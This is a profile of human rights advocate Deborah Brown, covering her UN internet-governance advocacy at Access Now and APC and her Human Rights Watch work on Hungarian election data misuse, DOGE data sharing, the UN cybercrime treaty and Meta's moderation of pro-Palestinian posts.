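# Deborah Brown: her career from the Association for Progressive Communications to Human Rights Watch

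## Who is Deborah Brown, and what did she do before Human Rights Watch?

Deborah Brown is an American human rights advocate and deputy director of the Technology, Rights and Investigations division at Human Rights Watch, the New York organisation that documents rights abuses around the world. Human Rights Watch's *Deborah Brown* page lists her areas as platform accountability (how far social media companies answer for what they do to users), cybercrime, and the exploitation of personal data in elections. At Human Rights Watch, she has written about voters' data in Hungary, investigated Meta's handling of posts on Facebook and Instagram, and campaigned over the UN's cybercrime treaty. Before joining, she worked for about seven years at two smaller groups, Access and the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), where much of her job was trying to get human rights language into UN documents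 about the internet.

### Education and early jobs

Brown trained as a ballet dancer until she was about 20, then took a bachelor's degree in political science and human rights at Barnard College in New York. She has a master's degree in democracy and governance from Georgetown University; Arab studies is also listed in the biographies from her APC years. When APC announced her arrival in 2014, it mentioned that she had also worked at the National Democratic Institute and the International Foundation for Electoral Systems, two Washington organisations that support elections and democratic institutions abroad.

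Her interest in the internet began when she was preparing to spend a summer in Syria. In a 2014 interview with APC, she recalled finding that she would need special tools there to open websites she relied on. She learned about proxies, servers that fetch blocked pages on a user's behalf, and Tor, a network that passes traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers so that nobody watching can easily tell who is visiting which site. A few years later she won a human rights fellowship with the UN Foundation and the UN Association of the USA that let her choose a research topic. She chose human rights online and has worked on the subject since.

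In the same interview she called the relation between technology and human rights a "cat and mouse game" in which users feel empowered by a new tool, the authorities learn to use technology for greater control, and the users have to respond again. She wanted to help the user "get a step or two ahead" through policy, since she was, in her words, not a techie.

### Access and the surveillance debate of 2013

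By January 2013 Brown was writing for Access, a digital rights group later renamed Access Now, where she became a senior policy analyst. She followed government negotiations about the internet, including those at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, and the ten-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a pair of UN conferences held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. She also led Access's work at the UN Human Rights Council and at NETmundial, a meeting on the future of internet governance that Brazil hosted in São Paulo in April 2014.

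Her early posts on Access Now's *Deborah Brown* page are mostly guides for outsiders, such as a primer on an ITU policy forum, but she also covered a crackdown on bloggers in Azerbaijan. That October she wrote about an Azerbaijani government app that had released the final results of a presidential election the day before the vote.

Earlier that year Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, had leaked documents on mass surveillance, and from September Brown's posts for Access Now were mostly about that surveillance. She argued that it violates human rights and that the UN should treat it as such. On 1 November 2013 Brazil and Germany introduced a General Assembly resolution on the right to privacy in the digital age. Three weeks later Access Now wrote to the Assembly's members with Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Privacy International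 and Human Rights Watch, Brown's future employer, and urged them to "take a stand against indiscriminate practices such as mass surveillance". When the resolution passed on 26 November, she called it a critical first step. By February 2014 she saw a chance for wider reform. She wanted a single global internet that stayed secure, protected users' rights wherever they connected, and gave the public a say in decisions.

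The privacy resolution matters for what came next, because she went on to reuse its language.

### APC and internet governance

Brown joined APC in June 2014 as a senior project coordinator. APC is a network of organisations and individuals, mostly in the global south, who want information and communication technologies to serve social justice and development. At the end of 2015 it had 70 members in more than 47 countries. By July 2016 she was leading its global advocacy, and APC's *Deborah Brown* page lists her as global policy advocacy lead. She represented the network at the Human Rights Council, the General Assembly and the ITU, and on a civil society council attached to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

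Brown worked in internet governance, which covers the shared rules, standards and decisions that shape how the internet develops and is used. In the 2014 interview, she tried to explain why activists should care about it. The engineers who set technical standards can adopt stronger encryption, which lets human rights defenders work securely. A national parliament can ban any video or post that it finds insulting to the government or to a religion. Governments at the UN can reaffirm that people have the same rights online as offline, and activists can then hold their own government to that commitment. She thought it was easier to push for a good policy to be implemented than to work under a hostile one.

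People in this field often disagree about who should make decisions. In a *multilateral* process, governments negotiate with one another, while a *multistakeholder* process also includes companies, engineers, academics and civil society groups. The definition of internet governance that governments agreed on in Tunis in 2005 includes governments, the private sector and civil society "in their respective roles", but doesn't specify those roles.

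### How APC tried to change a UN text

The ten-year review of the summits, known as WSIS+10, shows how a group with no vote does this. In July 2014 the General Assembly decided that the review would end with a two-day meeting in December 2015 and a text that only governments would negotiate. Diplomats from Latvia and the United Arab Emirates led the drafting. They circulated a "non-paper" (an informal draft), then a zero draft, then a fuller draft on 4 November 2015. Groups outside government could send written comments on each version and speak at two one-day consultations, in July and October. Beyond that, they had to approach diplomats wherever they could.

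APC began with a form titled *General Assembly's overall review of the implementation of WSIS outcomes*, which had Brown's name at the top. The positions in it are the network's, and APC's members had contributed to them. Most of the form is a table that goes through the draft paragraph by paragraph, with the words APC wanted to add or delete on the left and its reasons on the right. Very often, the reason is that governments had already agreed to the same words elsewhere. APC took sentences from the Geneva Declaration of 2003, Human Rights Council resolutions and the outcome of a UNESCO conference, so a diplomat who rejected one would have to explain why his government had accepted it before.

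APC filed a second form, on the zero draft, under the same title and again with Brown as the contact. APC asked for a separate section on human rights near the front of the document. For the paragraph on privacy, it borrowed two sentences from General Assembly resolution 69/166, the 2014 successor to the privacy resolution that Brown had followed at Access. One would have states recognise that arbitrary surveillance violates privacy and free expression, and the other would encourage them to review their surveillance laws and practices, including those on mass surveillance.

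Meanwhile, in October, representatives of 47 organisations from 24 countries met in New York and wrote a joint submission. Intellectual Property Watch's *Users, Governments Give Views On Internet Governance Going Forward* (2015) reported that Brown also moderated a panel at the UN with the Brazilian and US ambassadors and speakers from civil society and the mobile phone industry.

The November draft had a separate human rights section and stronger language on surveillance. APC welcomed both in its reply, *Comments from the Association for Progressive Communications* (2015), for which Brown was one of three contacts. The draft also tied privacy to countries' "applicable obligations" under human rights law, and APC objected that "applicable" would let governments qualify duties they already had. The word is gone from the final version, the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level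 meeting of the General Assembly* (2016), which the Assembly adopted on 16 December 2015.

The rest of APC's list had mixed fortunes:

| What APC asked for | What the final text contains |
|---|---|
| A separate section on human rights | A separate section |
| The Geneva Declaration's wording on the universality and indivisibility of all rights | Nearly the same wording |
| A statement that arbitrary surveillance violates privacy and free expression | Nothing |
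| Encouragement to states to review surveillance law and practice | A call on states to do so, in nearly the same words |
| Recognition that encryption and anonymity can protect privacy and free expression | Nothing |
| Explicit mention of economic, social and cultural rights | No explicit mention |
| Companies' responsibility to respect rights and provide remedies | Nothing |
| Fifteen more years for the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's open annual meeting on the subject | Ten more years |

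It is hard to tell how much of this was APC's doing, because dozens of groups had asked for the human rights section. Nagaraj (2016), in *Civil Society Participation in the Negotiations of the Ten Year Overall Review*, a study for the London group Global Partners Digital, judged that section to be perhaps civil society's most significant effect on the text, since it survived the resistance of many countries. He did not claim to have shown causation, though his contacts with government negotiators suggested that they had found civil society's wording useful. The surveillance sentence is even harder to credit to anyone in particular, because the Assembly had adopted it a year earlier and might have repeated it anyway. Access Now's *Human rights central to new WSIS agreement at United Nations* still counted it as a win for privacy.

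In November 2015, while the talks were still running, Brown described civil society's influence as "rather limited" in *WSIS+10 Review*, a post for a blog of the Freedom Online Coalition (a group of governments that support internet freedom). She blamed the General Assembly's rules, which give outsiders a much smaller role than they had at the original summits, and she expected governments to settle the text in private. The participants Nagaraj surveyed mostly agreed with her, and only three of 19 thought they had had adequate formal opportunities to take part.

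She objected to the draft's substance because she thought it emphasized security at the expense of rights. In her reading, it treated online safety as a matter of national security and cyberterrorism for governments to manage, a framing governments can use to silence critics. She called the choice between human rights and security a false dichotomy. The draft even treated online violence against women as a cybersecurity problem, while she wanted governments to treat it as a human rights issue.

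On the day of adoption, Brown read the *Statement from the Association for Progressive Communications* (2015) at the UN on behalf of APC's executive director, Anriette Esterhuysen. In it, APC regretted that governments had treated business only as a partner, without also recognising it as "an actor with human rights responsibilities".

That regret concerned the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which APC had asked governments to cite. The Human Rights Council endorsed the principles in 2011, but they are not legally binding on companies. Under the principles, companies should avoid harming people's rights, address harm they are involved in and help to remedy it, while states still have a duty to protect people from abuse by business. The point failed in New York but made more progress in Geneva, where the Human Rights Council recognised companies' responsibilities in a resolution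 on the internet, which APC welcomed for that reason in July 2018.

### The 2016 fight over a Human Rights Council resolution

In July 2016, Brown explained an earlier resolution in that series in a post for APC, *HRC resolution on human rights on the internet*. Some news reports had claimed that democracies such as India and South Africa voted against condemning internet shutdowns. She went through the Council's procedure to show that no state had voted against the resolution.

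A group of states, here led by Sweden, submits a text, and states that object to it propose amendments. The sponsors may then revise the text aloud to meet some of the objections, and any state still dissatisfied can force a separate vote on each amendment. If the amendments fail, the Council can still adopt the whole resolution by consensus, and a state that dislikes a paragraph can dissociate itself from it without voting against the resolution. China and Russia had proposed four amendments in 2016. They withdrew one and lost the others by 25 votes to 17, 23 to 15 and 24 to 18, with several abstentions each time. The resolution then passed by consensus, and China dissociated itself from two paragraphs.

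The first of the defeated amendments would have deleted a phrase from human rights treaties that says free expression applies "regardless of frontiers" and through any medium. Brown objected that two earlier resolutions had contained the phrase, and that it was central to how the UN's Human Rights Committee applies free expression to the internet. Another would have replaced a "human rights based approach" to expanding internet access with a "comprehensive and integrated approach". Critics had called the original wording vague. Brown answered that the replacement was just as vague, and that vagueness could be useful because political bodies often agree on a broad principle first and work out the details over the years. The last amendment would have added language on online hate speech. Brown did not object to the language itself, but she thought the draft already covered the point and feared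 that governments might use the addition to justify controlling content.

The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research group, considered the first of these less serious. It concluded that there was no real loss in purely legal terms, because the amended text would still have referred to Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which contains the deleted phrase.

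That seems right on the law, and Brown conceded that the amendments were "rather mild" compared with the 30 that a resolution on human rights defenders had faced that March. Her stronger argument was about tactics. States opposed to other human rights resolutions that year had proposed many amendments and then forced votes on the whole text. Until then the UN had been united on rights online, and a split vote would have let dissenting governments say that they had never accepted that a shutdown violates human rights law. It is hard to know whether China and Russia meant to force such a split, since they did not call a vote on the final text.

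### Gender and cybersecurity

Brown wrote repeatedly about the debate over security. *A Rights-based approach to cybersecurity* (Brown and Esterhuysen, 2018) sets out recommendations from a meeting on the subject at the 2017 Internet Governance Forum. In April 2020, APC and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom published her most substantial research from this period, a paper she wrote with Allison Pytlak. The Canadian foreign ministry had commissioned it with a UN working group in mind, where governments were discussing how states should behave in cyberspace.

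In *Why Gender Matters in International Cyber Security*, Brown and Pytlak (2020) argued that the same cyber incident can harm women and men differently because of existing inequalities. According to the ITU, 48 percent of women and 58 percent of men used the internet in 2019. Women who are online may depend on it more, for instance where family duties keep them from working or studying outside the home. Brown and Pytlak also cited a WikiLeaks release that exposed the private details of almost all adult women in Turkey. The data could help a violent former husband find a woman in hiding, though WikiLeaks did not appear to have intended to endanger the women.

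The part on internet shutdowns draws on interviews with people in or from seven countries who had lived through shutdowns or worked on them. A woman in Delhi who shared her live location when she travelled at night could not do so during a shutdown. In Cameroon and Ethiopia, shutdowns stopped women from selling household goods through WhatsApp and Telegram groups. In Pakistan's tribal areas, where the internet had been off since 2016, men could still go to school, but women who had studied online had to drop out. A Venezuelan researcher had fewer than four hours of reliable internet a day and left the country largely for that reason.

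These accounts make the mechanism plausible but cannot show how large the difference is. Every interviewee was a woman except one queer person from Iran, so there is no comparison with men in the same shutdown, and Brown and Pytlak stated that their cases were not representative. The evidence also doesn't fully match the paper's title, because nearly all the shutdowns it covers are ones that governments imposed on their own people. Brown and Pytlak extrapolated from these to cross-border attacks, for which they had only a couple of examples, such as the attack that took Liberia offline in 2016.

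They base their recommendations to governments on this mechanism. For example, they say that when states define the "critical infrastructure" that nobody should attack, states should ask who would suffer from its loss, and how.

### The move to Human Rights Watch

Brown had changed jobs by the time that paper appeared. APC published an article of hers on cybersecurity in late November 2019, and an older version of Human Rights Watch's *Deborah Brown* page lists a piece by her dated 25 March 2020, so she probably moved that winter. In that piece, Human Rights Watch's *Closing the ‘Digital Divide’ Critical in COVID-19 Response* (2020), she pointed out that lockdowns had moved schooling, medicine and worship online, though 46 percent of the world's population had no internet access. She asked governments and companies to lift data caps and drop eligibility tests for cheap connections. Six days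 later, in Human Rights Watch's *Countries should end internet shutdowns during COVID-19* (2020), she argued that shutdowns in a pandemic "directly harm people’s health and lives".

The organisation called her its senior digital rights researcher and advocate at that point, and later a senior researcher on technology and human rights. She was acting associate director in December 2023, when it published its report on Meta, and had become deputy director by August 2024. Just Security, a US website about law and national security to which she has contributed, still listed her as deputy director on its *Deborah Brown* page in September 2026.

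## What has she argued about governments, personal data and cybercrime law?

Much of Brown's work at Human Rights Watch concerns governments that hold or can demand people's personal data and then use it for purposes those people never agreed to. Her most detailed case is in *Trapped in a Web* (2022), a Human Rights Watch report on Hungary's election of 3 April 2022, when Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won a fourth consecutive term. According to the acknowledgments, Brown researched and wrote the report, and her colleague Gabi Ivens ran the technical tests.

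The researchers interviewed 35 people, including privacy experts, journalists, political consultants and party representatives. They also spoke to nine people whose data had been misused by campaigns, some of them clients of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (TASZ). Ivens tested the parties' websites with Blacklight, a tool that opens a page as a visitor would and records which outside companies receive data.

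### From a vaccine form to a campaign email

One of the nine was a 36-year-old lawyer from the Budapest area, whom Brown called "Zsofia". For years Zsofia had used her right to block direct mailings from the government. On 7 December 2020 the government opened a website where people could register for a Covid vaccine. The site asked for an email address and phone number, and people could agree to future contact. Zsofia read the privacy notice and still had no idea what future contact meant, but she didn't want to miss anything about the vaccine.

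For a year, the government used the mailing list roughly as people expected. Of the 16 emails from 2021 that Brown reviewed, 14 were about vaccination. Then, on 8 January 2022, the government wrote to the list about a higher minimum wage, tax cuts and extra money for pensioners and families. When Zsofia received an email about the government's priorities that month, she felt the government was misusing its power. On 24 February, recipients read that the opposition wanted to send Hungarian soldiers and weapons to Ukraine, which Brown considered a misrepresentation of the opposition's position. On 28 March, six days before the election, the government asked the list's members, about 6.5 million voters, to vote its way in an anti-LGBT referendum held on election day.

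The government's information centre, not Fidesz, sent these emails, though they repeated the party's campaign positions. Brown had much weaker evidence that the party itself had obtained state data. Four of the nine interviewees had received calls or texts from Fidesz and did not recall giving it their numbers for campaigning. One of them, who lives abroad, remembered giving her number only to register for the vaccine. That is suggestive, but Human Rights Watch could not check the party's voter database.

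Brown based her objection to the emails on *purpose limitation*, the data protection rule that an organisation may not use data collected for one stated purpose for another without notice or justification. The rule is part of Hungarian law and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The privacy notice described a site for information about vaccination, so Brown argued that the government could use the addresses only to send such information.

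Hungary's data protection authority (NAIH) disagreed in an opinion of 2 April 2022. It reasoned that people had consented to "subsequent contact", which was not limited to Covid. Brown's argument is stronger. If "contact" counts as a purpose, a government can write its notice so broadly that the rule never forbids anything. The consent was also doubtful, because several interviewees believed they could not get a vaccine without registering.

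The courts did not resolve the data protection question that spring because they were applying election law. The National Election Commission held that the February email was ordinary government information and said it had no authority to examine data protection. The Supreme Court partly reversed that decision on 5 March. Six days later the Constitutional Court annulled the Supreme Court's ruling, reasoning that the government had a duty to tell citizens its position on a war in a neighbouring country.

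Brown found the same pattern elsewhere. The tax authority mailed families who had applied for a tax benefit a letter signed by Orbán that criticized a former prime minister from the opposition. Two days before the vote, the Chamber of Agriculture emailed a message from Orbán to its members, including small food businesses that must register with it. NAIH did find a breach in that case and issued a warning.

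She also criticised the opposition. Six parties pooled the contact details of supporters who had agreed to be contacted, but their privacy policies didn't name Datadat, the company that stored the database. Some voters received automated calls from the opposition and could not explain how it had their numbers. Ivens detected third-party trackers on the websites of every party she tested. Brown concluded that the opposition had put privacy at risk, but she found no evidence that its handling of data had made the election unfair.

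She did not claim that the misuse of data decided the election or try to measure whether such campaigning works, and she did not present the interviewees as a representative sample. She could describe parts of the opposition's operation in more detail because it had answered more of her questions than Fidesz had.

### The replies and the 2026 ruling

The government replied on 1 December 2022, the day the report came out. It denied misusing personal data and said people had agreed to hear from it when they signed up for the newsletter on the vaccine site.

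Századvég, a Hungarian foundation that runs a monitoring project on foreign-funded campaign groups, called the report's claims "grossly exaggerated". It argued that Hungary had strengthened data protection since 2010, for example by giving NAIH the power to impose fines, and that nobody could give NAIH instructions. It said the call for EU proceedings against Hungary showed that Human Rights Watch had a political motive. It also criticized the report for setting out no objective criteria for its judgments.

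The criticism of the method somewhat weakens the broader claims, since nine interviews can't show how common the unwanted calls were. It does little to weaken the vaccine case, which rests on emails that the government did not deny sending. On NAIH's independence, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Hungary broke EU law when it abolished the previous commissioner's office to make way for the new authority. TASZ welcomed the judgment in *The Hungarian data protection authority was conceived in sin*. But the ruling concerned how the authority was created and doesn't show that anyone pressured it in 2022.

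The Budapest court of appeal answered the data protection question in August 2026. TASZ had sued on behalf of a client who kept receiving political messages, and the court ruled in the client's favour. Népszava's *Megvan a jogerős ítélet, nem lehetett volna az Orbán-kormány propagandáját küldeni* (2026) reported that, under the final judgment, the government could use the vaccine site's data only for vaccination and handling the epidemic. Every other message was unlawful, according to RTL.hu's *Bíróság* (2026), and TASZ now wants the state to destroy the database. The judgment supports Brown's reading of purpose limitation over those of the government and NAIH.

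By then there had been another election. According to a file of Hungary's Constitutional Court (Alkotmánybíróság, 2026), a voter who had registered on the vaccine site in 2020 received a "National Petition" email from Orbán on 31 March 2026 and complained to the election commission that this was campaigning.

Orbán lost power in the April 2026 election. His successor, Péter Magyar, dismissed the heads of all four main national security agencies in June, as XpatLoop's *Hungary's National Security Leadership Swept Away in Major Government Shake-Up* (2026) reported. The data protection authority, which Brown had wanted made independent, still had the same president, Attila Péterfalvi, around the start of July, according to a letter from NAIH (2026).

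### DOGE and the "information silos"

In June 2020, before the Hungarian case, Brown and her Human Rights Watch colleague Amos Toh wrote in Just Security about how digital contact tracing could worsen inequality. The technology uses phones to find people exposed to Covid-19.

In April 2025 she applied purpose limitation to the United States in *DOGE’s Growing Reach into Personal Data*, published by Just Security. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, and its work inside federal agencies had already led to lawsuits. On 20 March President Trump had ordered agencies to change or scrap rules that stopped them from sharing unclassified records with one another. He also wanted the federal government to have "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money. The administration said "information silos" allowed waste,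 fraud and abuse, and made government inefficient.

Brown saw the silos as a way to put purpose limitation into practice, because they keep data with the agency that collected it. Without them, she expected that the government could combine the agencies' records into a profile of every person in the country. Officials could use such profiles to find immigrants for deportation or to discriminate against gay and transgender employees. They could also refuse someone a student loan or Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, because of an unrelated or mistaken record. Some people might stop using public services for fear of what another agency would do with their details.

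She also doubted that the plan would save money. She argued that linking databases spreads their errors, creates a more valuable target for hackers and foreign governments, and would be very hard to undo. This part of her case is less persuasive, because checking one agency's records against another's is an obvious way to catch certain kinds of fraud, and she didn't say which checks she would allow. Purpose limitation doesn't rule them all out, since it permits a new use with notice or justification. Her better point was that "efficiency" could justify almost any new use, as "subsequent contact" had in Hungary, because it was not defined and there was no way to measure it.

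But Hungary had a strong law and an authority that declined to enforce it against the government, while the United States had no comprehensive data protection law. The Privacy Act, a Watergate-era statute, limits how US federal agencies collect, use and share information about citizens and permanent residents. It mostly leaves out everyone else, including many of the immigrants Brown thought were most at risk. She considered this exclusion inconsistent with international human rights standards, which require a state to protect the personal data it controls, whatever the person's nationality.

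She thought the order probably broke even the Privacy Act, which requires advance notice and public consultation before such changes to the sharing rules. She asked Congress to extend the Act to everyone, pass a comprehensive law and make agencies delete any data they had improperly shared. Most of the harms in the article were predictions, unlike in Hungary, where she had been able to read the emails.

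### The campaign against the UN cybercrime treaty

Brown's other long-running subject is what governments can demand from companies and from each other in the name of fighting cybercrime. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty from 2001, has 82 parties, including the United States, but Russia never signed it. Russia proposed a UN treaty instead, and in December 2019 the General Assembly agreed to have one drafted.

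In *Proposed UN Cybercrime Treaty Could Undermine Human Rights*, published by Human Rights Watch in January 2021, Brown wrote that Russia's role in the treaty process should give delegations pause because it had been tightening its control over the internet at home. She added that the resolution that began the process was very vague about what counted as cybercrime, and that governments had already exploited such vagueness in national laws. Egypt, a co-sponsor of the resolution, was using its 2018 cybercrime law against journalists and bloggers. She asked delegations to let civil society take part, webcast the meetings and put the documents online, much as APC had sought access to the WSIS+10 talks.

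In January 2022, Brown's organisation, Human Rights Watch, led a joint letter with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, asking for clear safeguards in the proposed UN cybercrime treaty. That April it told the drafting committee that it was "not convinced" the world needed such a treaty, but it still commented on the draft's provisions (Human Rights Watch, 2022). Brown (2023), in *UN Cybercrime Treaty*, warned that the text might help governments pursue critics across borders and make real cybercrime harder to investigate. In January 2024, before what was meant to be the last round of talks, over 100 groups called on states to confine the treaty to cybercrime and add strong safeguards, or reject it, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Draft Cybercrime Treaty Threatens Rights* (2024).

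Negotiators needed an extra session to agree on the text of the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which they did on 8 August 2024. Brown took part in the negotiations, according to CIVICUS's *The Cybercrime Convention risks becoming a tool for global surveillance*. The General Assembly adopted the convention without a vote that December, and within days Brown was urging states not to ratify it.

The text had improved in one important respect, its list of crimes. Russia had wanted it to cover extremism, subversion and "discrediting the authorities", and Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* contrasted these with the hacking and fraud in the final version. Brown had feared early on that the treaty would follow Russia's domestic approach, but the list of crimes did not. It is hard to say how much the campaign contributed, because governments had also fought among themselves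 over which crimes to include.

However, the treaty's rules on evidence also cover crimes outside its list, and this became the campaign's main objection. Each party must give its authorities broad powers of electronic surveillance, including real-time interception of internet traffic. It must also help other parties obtain evidence of any "serious crime", meaning any offence that carries a possible sentence of at least four years under domestic law. A government can therefore make criticism of itself a "serious crime" by setting a high enough penalty.

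Human Rights Watch's *UN Treaty Signing Highlights Vietnam’s Curb on Online Dissent* (2025), an article for The Diplomat, illustrated this with the case of the journalist Truong Huy San, known as Huy Duc. In June 2024 he posted about the growing political power of Vietnam's police. Days later police arrested him for "abusing the rights to democratic freedoms", an offence that carries up to seven years in prison. A court sentenced him to 30 months, but the offence still qualifies under the treaty because the treaty goes by the maximum penalty. In a similar future case, Vietnam could ask another country for a critic's payment records, search results or IP addresses.

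Meduza pointed out in response that the treaty doesn't require states to store everyone's traffic, only to be able to help with individual requests. The Budapest Convention also requires parties to be able to intercept traffic, and both treaties let a state refuse to hand over data when it suspects political persecution. But refusal is optional, and a government that treats its own critics as Vietnam does has little reason to turn down Vietnam's requests. Human Rights Watch conceded that Vietnam had not needed the treaty to convict Huy Duc, so the treaty adds danger mainly in cases where the evidence is abroad.

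Many governments in the global south saw the treaty as a way to get training, technical help and faster cooperation, UN News (2025) reported, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for quick ratification, backed by funding. The treaty sets up a network that investigators can contact at any hour. It is also the first international treaty to make sharing intimate images without consent an offence, according to Gulf Today's *65 countries sign first UN treaty to fight cybercrime* (2025).

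The signing was in Hanoi on 25 and 26 October 2025. Brown told the news agency AFP that Vietnam typically uses its laws to silence criticism of its leaders, and that Russia would "certainly be pleased". Human Rights Watch asked states not to sign, and those already committed to show what safeguards they had. Seventy-two states signed, while Just Security reported that observers had expected about 30.

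Since then Germany, Canada, India, Norway and the Netherlands have followed. On 4 December 2026, Propp (2026) counted 96 signatories, without the United States, and three ratifications in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. The treaty takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification. The campaign has failed to stop governments from signing. The low number of ratifications is not much of a success either, because national parliaments usually take years to ratify a treaty.

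Only three states, Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, have ratified the treaty, according to the Dutch government's treaty register, Verdragenbank's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*. Qatar declared that it would not be bound by Articles 14 to 16, which it said contradict Islamic law and its social values. Those articles cover child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent, and include some of the protections that supporters praised most.

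Russia and China already want to add to the treaty through a protocol, which governments will discuss in January 2027. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) described the proposals in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* Russia's draft brings back extremism offences and adds offences involving public disorder and historical content, along with wider surveillance and online undercover operations. China would criminalise intentionally spreading false information with AI. The EU, the United Kingdom and Norway have asked for proof of a gap in existing law before anyone writes new offences. Governments also failed in January 2026 to agree on how far civil society groups may take part in future treaty meetings.

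## What did her investigation of Facebook and Instagram find?

In December 2023 Brown and her colleague Rasha Younes, who worked on LGBT rights at Human Rights Watch, concluded that Meta was wrongly suppressing peaceful support for Palestinians on Facebook and Instagram. According to the acknowledgments, they researched and wrote *Meta's Broken Promises*, which Human Rights Watch published about ten weeks after the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October. *Meta's Broken Promises* examines content moderation, the decisions by a platform's staff or software to remove, restrict or demote what users post. Their evidence of individual errors is mostly convincing, but their broader claim that the censorship was "systemic and global" is harder to establish without data that only Meta has.

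### The 2021 report and Meta's promises

The promises in the title date from an earlier conflict. In May 2021, a dispute over Palestinian homes in East Jerusalem grew into 11 days of fighting between Israeli forces and armed groups in Gaza. Users reported hundreds of deleted posts and restricted accounts, and Human Rights Watch (2021) examined some of them that October. Instagram had removed a photograph as hate speech, although the caption said only that it showed the user's family's apartment building before Israeli missiles struck it. Instagram had also restricted the hashtag #AlAqsa because an armed group under US sanctions has a similar name. Al-Aqsa is the Jerusalem mosque where police were confronting demonstrators. Brown said Facebook was "silencing many people arbitrarily and without explanation".

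Human Rights Watch could not confirm that every restriction was unjustified, because Facebook would not discuss individual cases or share the underlying data. It therefore backed the Oversight Board's call for an independent investigation. Meta created the board to review its moderation decisions.

Meta commissioned Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy, to carry out the review. BSR could analyse Meta's own case data in Arabic and Hebrew, and in September 2022 it reported that the company's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' rights, including their freedom of expression. SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group, highlighted BSR's finding that Meta's systems had proactively detected potentially violating posts at a significantly higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew. According to the Free Speech Project's *Report finds Facebook censored Free Speech rights of Palestinian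 users* (2023), Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, and BSR called the resulting bias unintentional. The Intercept (2022) quoted BSR's finding that users had accumulated "false" strikes, penalties for posts that Meta had removed in error, and that these made their accounts less visible.

BSR made 21 recommendations. Meta (2023) committed to carrying out ten in full and four in part, was still assessing six, and declined one. In 2021, Meta had also promised to publish more about governments' requests to remove posts and to explain penalties to users more clearly.

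### How Brown and Younes collected their cases

In October 2023 Human Rights Watch asked people of any viewpoint to email evidence of censorship related to Israel and Palestine. It posted the request in English and Arabic on Instagram, X and TikTok, and in Hebrew on X only. It asked for screenshots of the original post, the date and country, any notice from the platform and the status of any appeal.

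By 28 November the researchers had reviewed 1,285 emailed reports. They excluded reports that lacked enough evidence or were not about Israel or Palestine. They checked each post, the comments around it and Meta's notice for anything that might incite violence, discrimination or hostility. If they could not confirm from the context that a post was peaceful support for Palestinians, they left it out. They added several cases that were already public.

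The investigation produced 1,050 cases from over 60 countries. In 1,049 of them, the content peacefully supported Palestinians. The exception was an Instagram post opposing a ceasefire until all the hostages were home and Hamas was destroyed.

Brown and Younes identified six kinds of restriction that each occurred at least 100 times. Meta removed posts, stories and comments, and suspended or permanently disabled accounts. It stopped some people from liking, commenting or sharing for between 24 hours and three months. Some could not follow or tag accounts, and some lost features such as live video. The sixth was *shadow banning*, which means making a user's posts or account less visible without telling the user.

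The restrictions often escalated. One Instagram user noticed their comments disappearing as "spam" a few hours after they posted them, and by the next day the comments were disappearing almost immediately. The user then could not like news posts about Palestine and, eventually, could not reply to comments on their own posts. In over 300 cases, people could not appeal, usually because the appeal button was missing or did nothing.

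Shadow banning was the hardest to verify. Several hundred users reported it, and some sent good evidence, such as search results that no longer showed their account. But many had only a hunch or a sudden fall in views, which can have other causes. Meta said on 18 October that it had fixed a bug that was reducing the reach of certain Instagram stories. Users continued to report shadow banning after that date, but they could not find out what had happened because Meta does not tell users when it demotes their posts.

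### Dangerous organisations, news and government requests

Brown and Younes blamed four things for these restrictions. The first was the Dangerous Organizations and Individuals policy, Meta's rule against content that praises or supports groups and people it lists as dangerous. Meta bases its list heavily on US terrorist designations, which include Hamas and the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine. Users may report on such groups, discuss them neutrally or condemn them. But Meta counts speaking positively about a listed group as praise, and quoting one without a suitable caption as support. If the user's intention is unclear, Meta removes the post.

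This rule applies widely in Gaza because Hamas was also the government there. Instagram removed reposts of a Turkish broadcaster's item in which Gaza's health ministry said that Israeli forces had ordered the evacuation of a children's hospital. Brown and Younes presumed that the reason was the ministry's link to Hamas. Users who break the rule can lose access to live video for 30 days, and Meta can stop recommending their posts to people who don't follow them. BSR pointed out in 2022 that the policy makes no exception for praising a listed group's work as a government, so Palestinians are more likely than Israelis to break it. This finding is one of the best supported in the report because it follows largely from Meta's own rules and doesn't depend on the cases people submitted.

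Some of the evidence is less clear-cut. Brown and Younes had more than 100 screenshots of removed posts that shared news coverage of hostage videos published by Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Human Rights Watch itself considered publishing those videos a serious violation of the laws of war. In December 2023 the Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* found that Meta had been right to ban hostage footage at first, to protect the victims' dignity, but should have let people share it in condemnation sooner. Some of the removals may therefore have resulted from a defensible policy that Meta kept for too long.

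The second cause was Meta's uneven use of its exception for newsworthy posts. Meta may leave up content that breaks its rules if the public interest outweighs the risk of harm, and it cites as an example a Ukrainian defence ministry video that shows a charred body. Yet six users reported that Meta had removed images of injured and dead people in Gaza's hospitals as incitement to violence, though none of them contained a call to violence. One was posted with a comment accusing Israel of bombing al-Ahli hospital. Human Rights Watch had found that the explosion there probably came from a rocket of a type Palestinian armed groups commonly use. The comment was therefore probably wrong, but that doesn't make it incitement. One approved video and six removals are too few to show that Meta treats the two wars differently.

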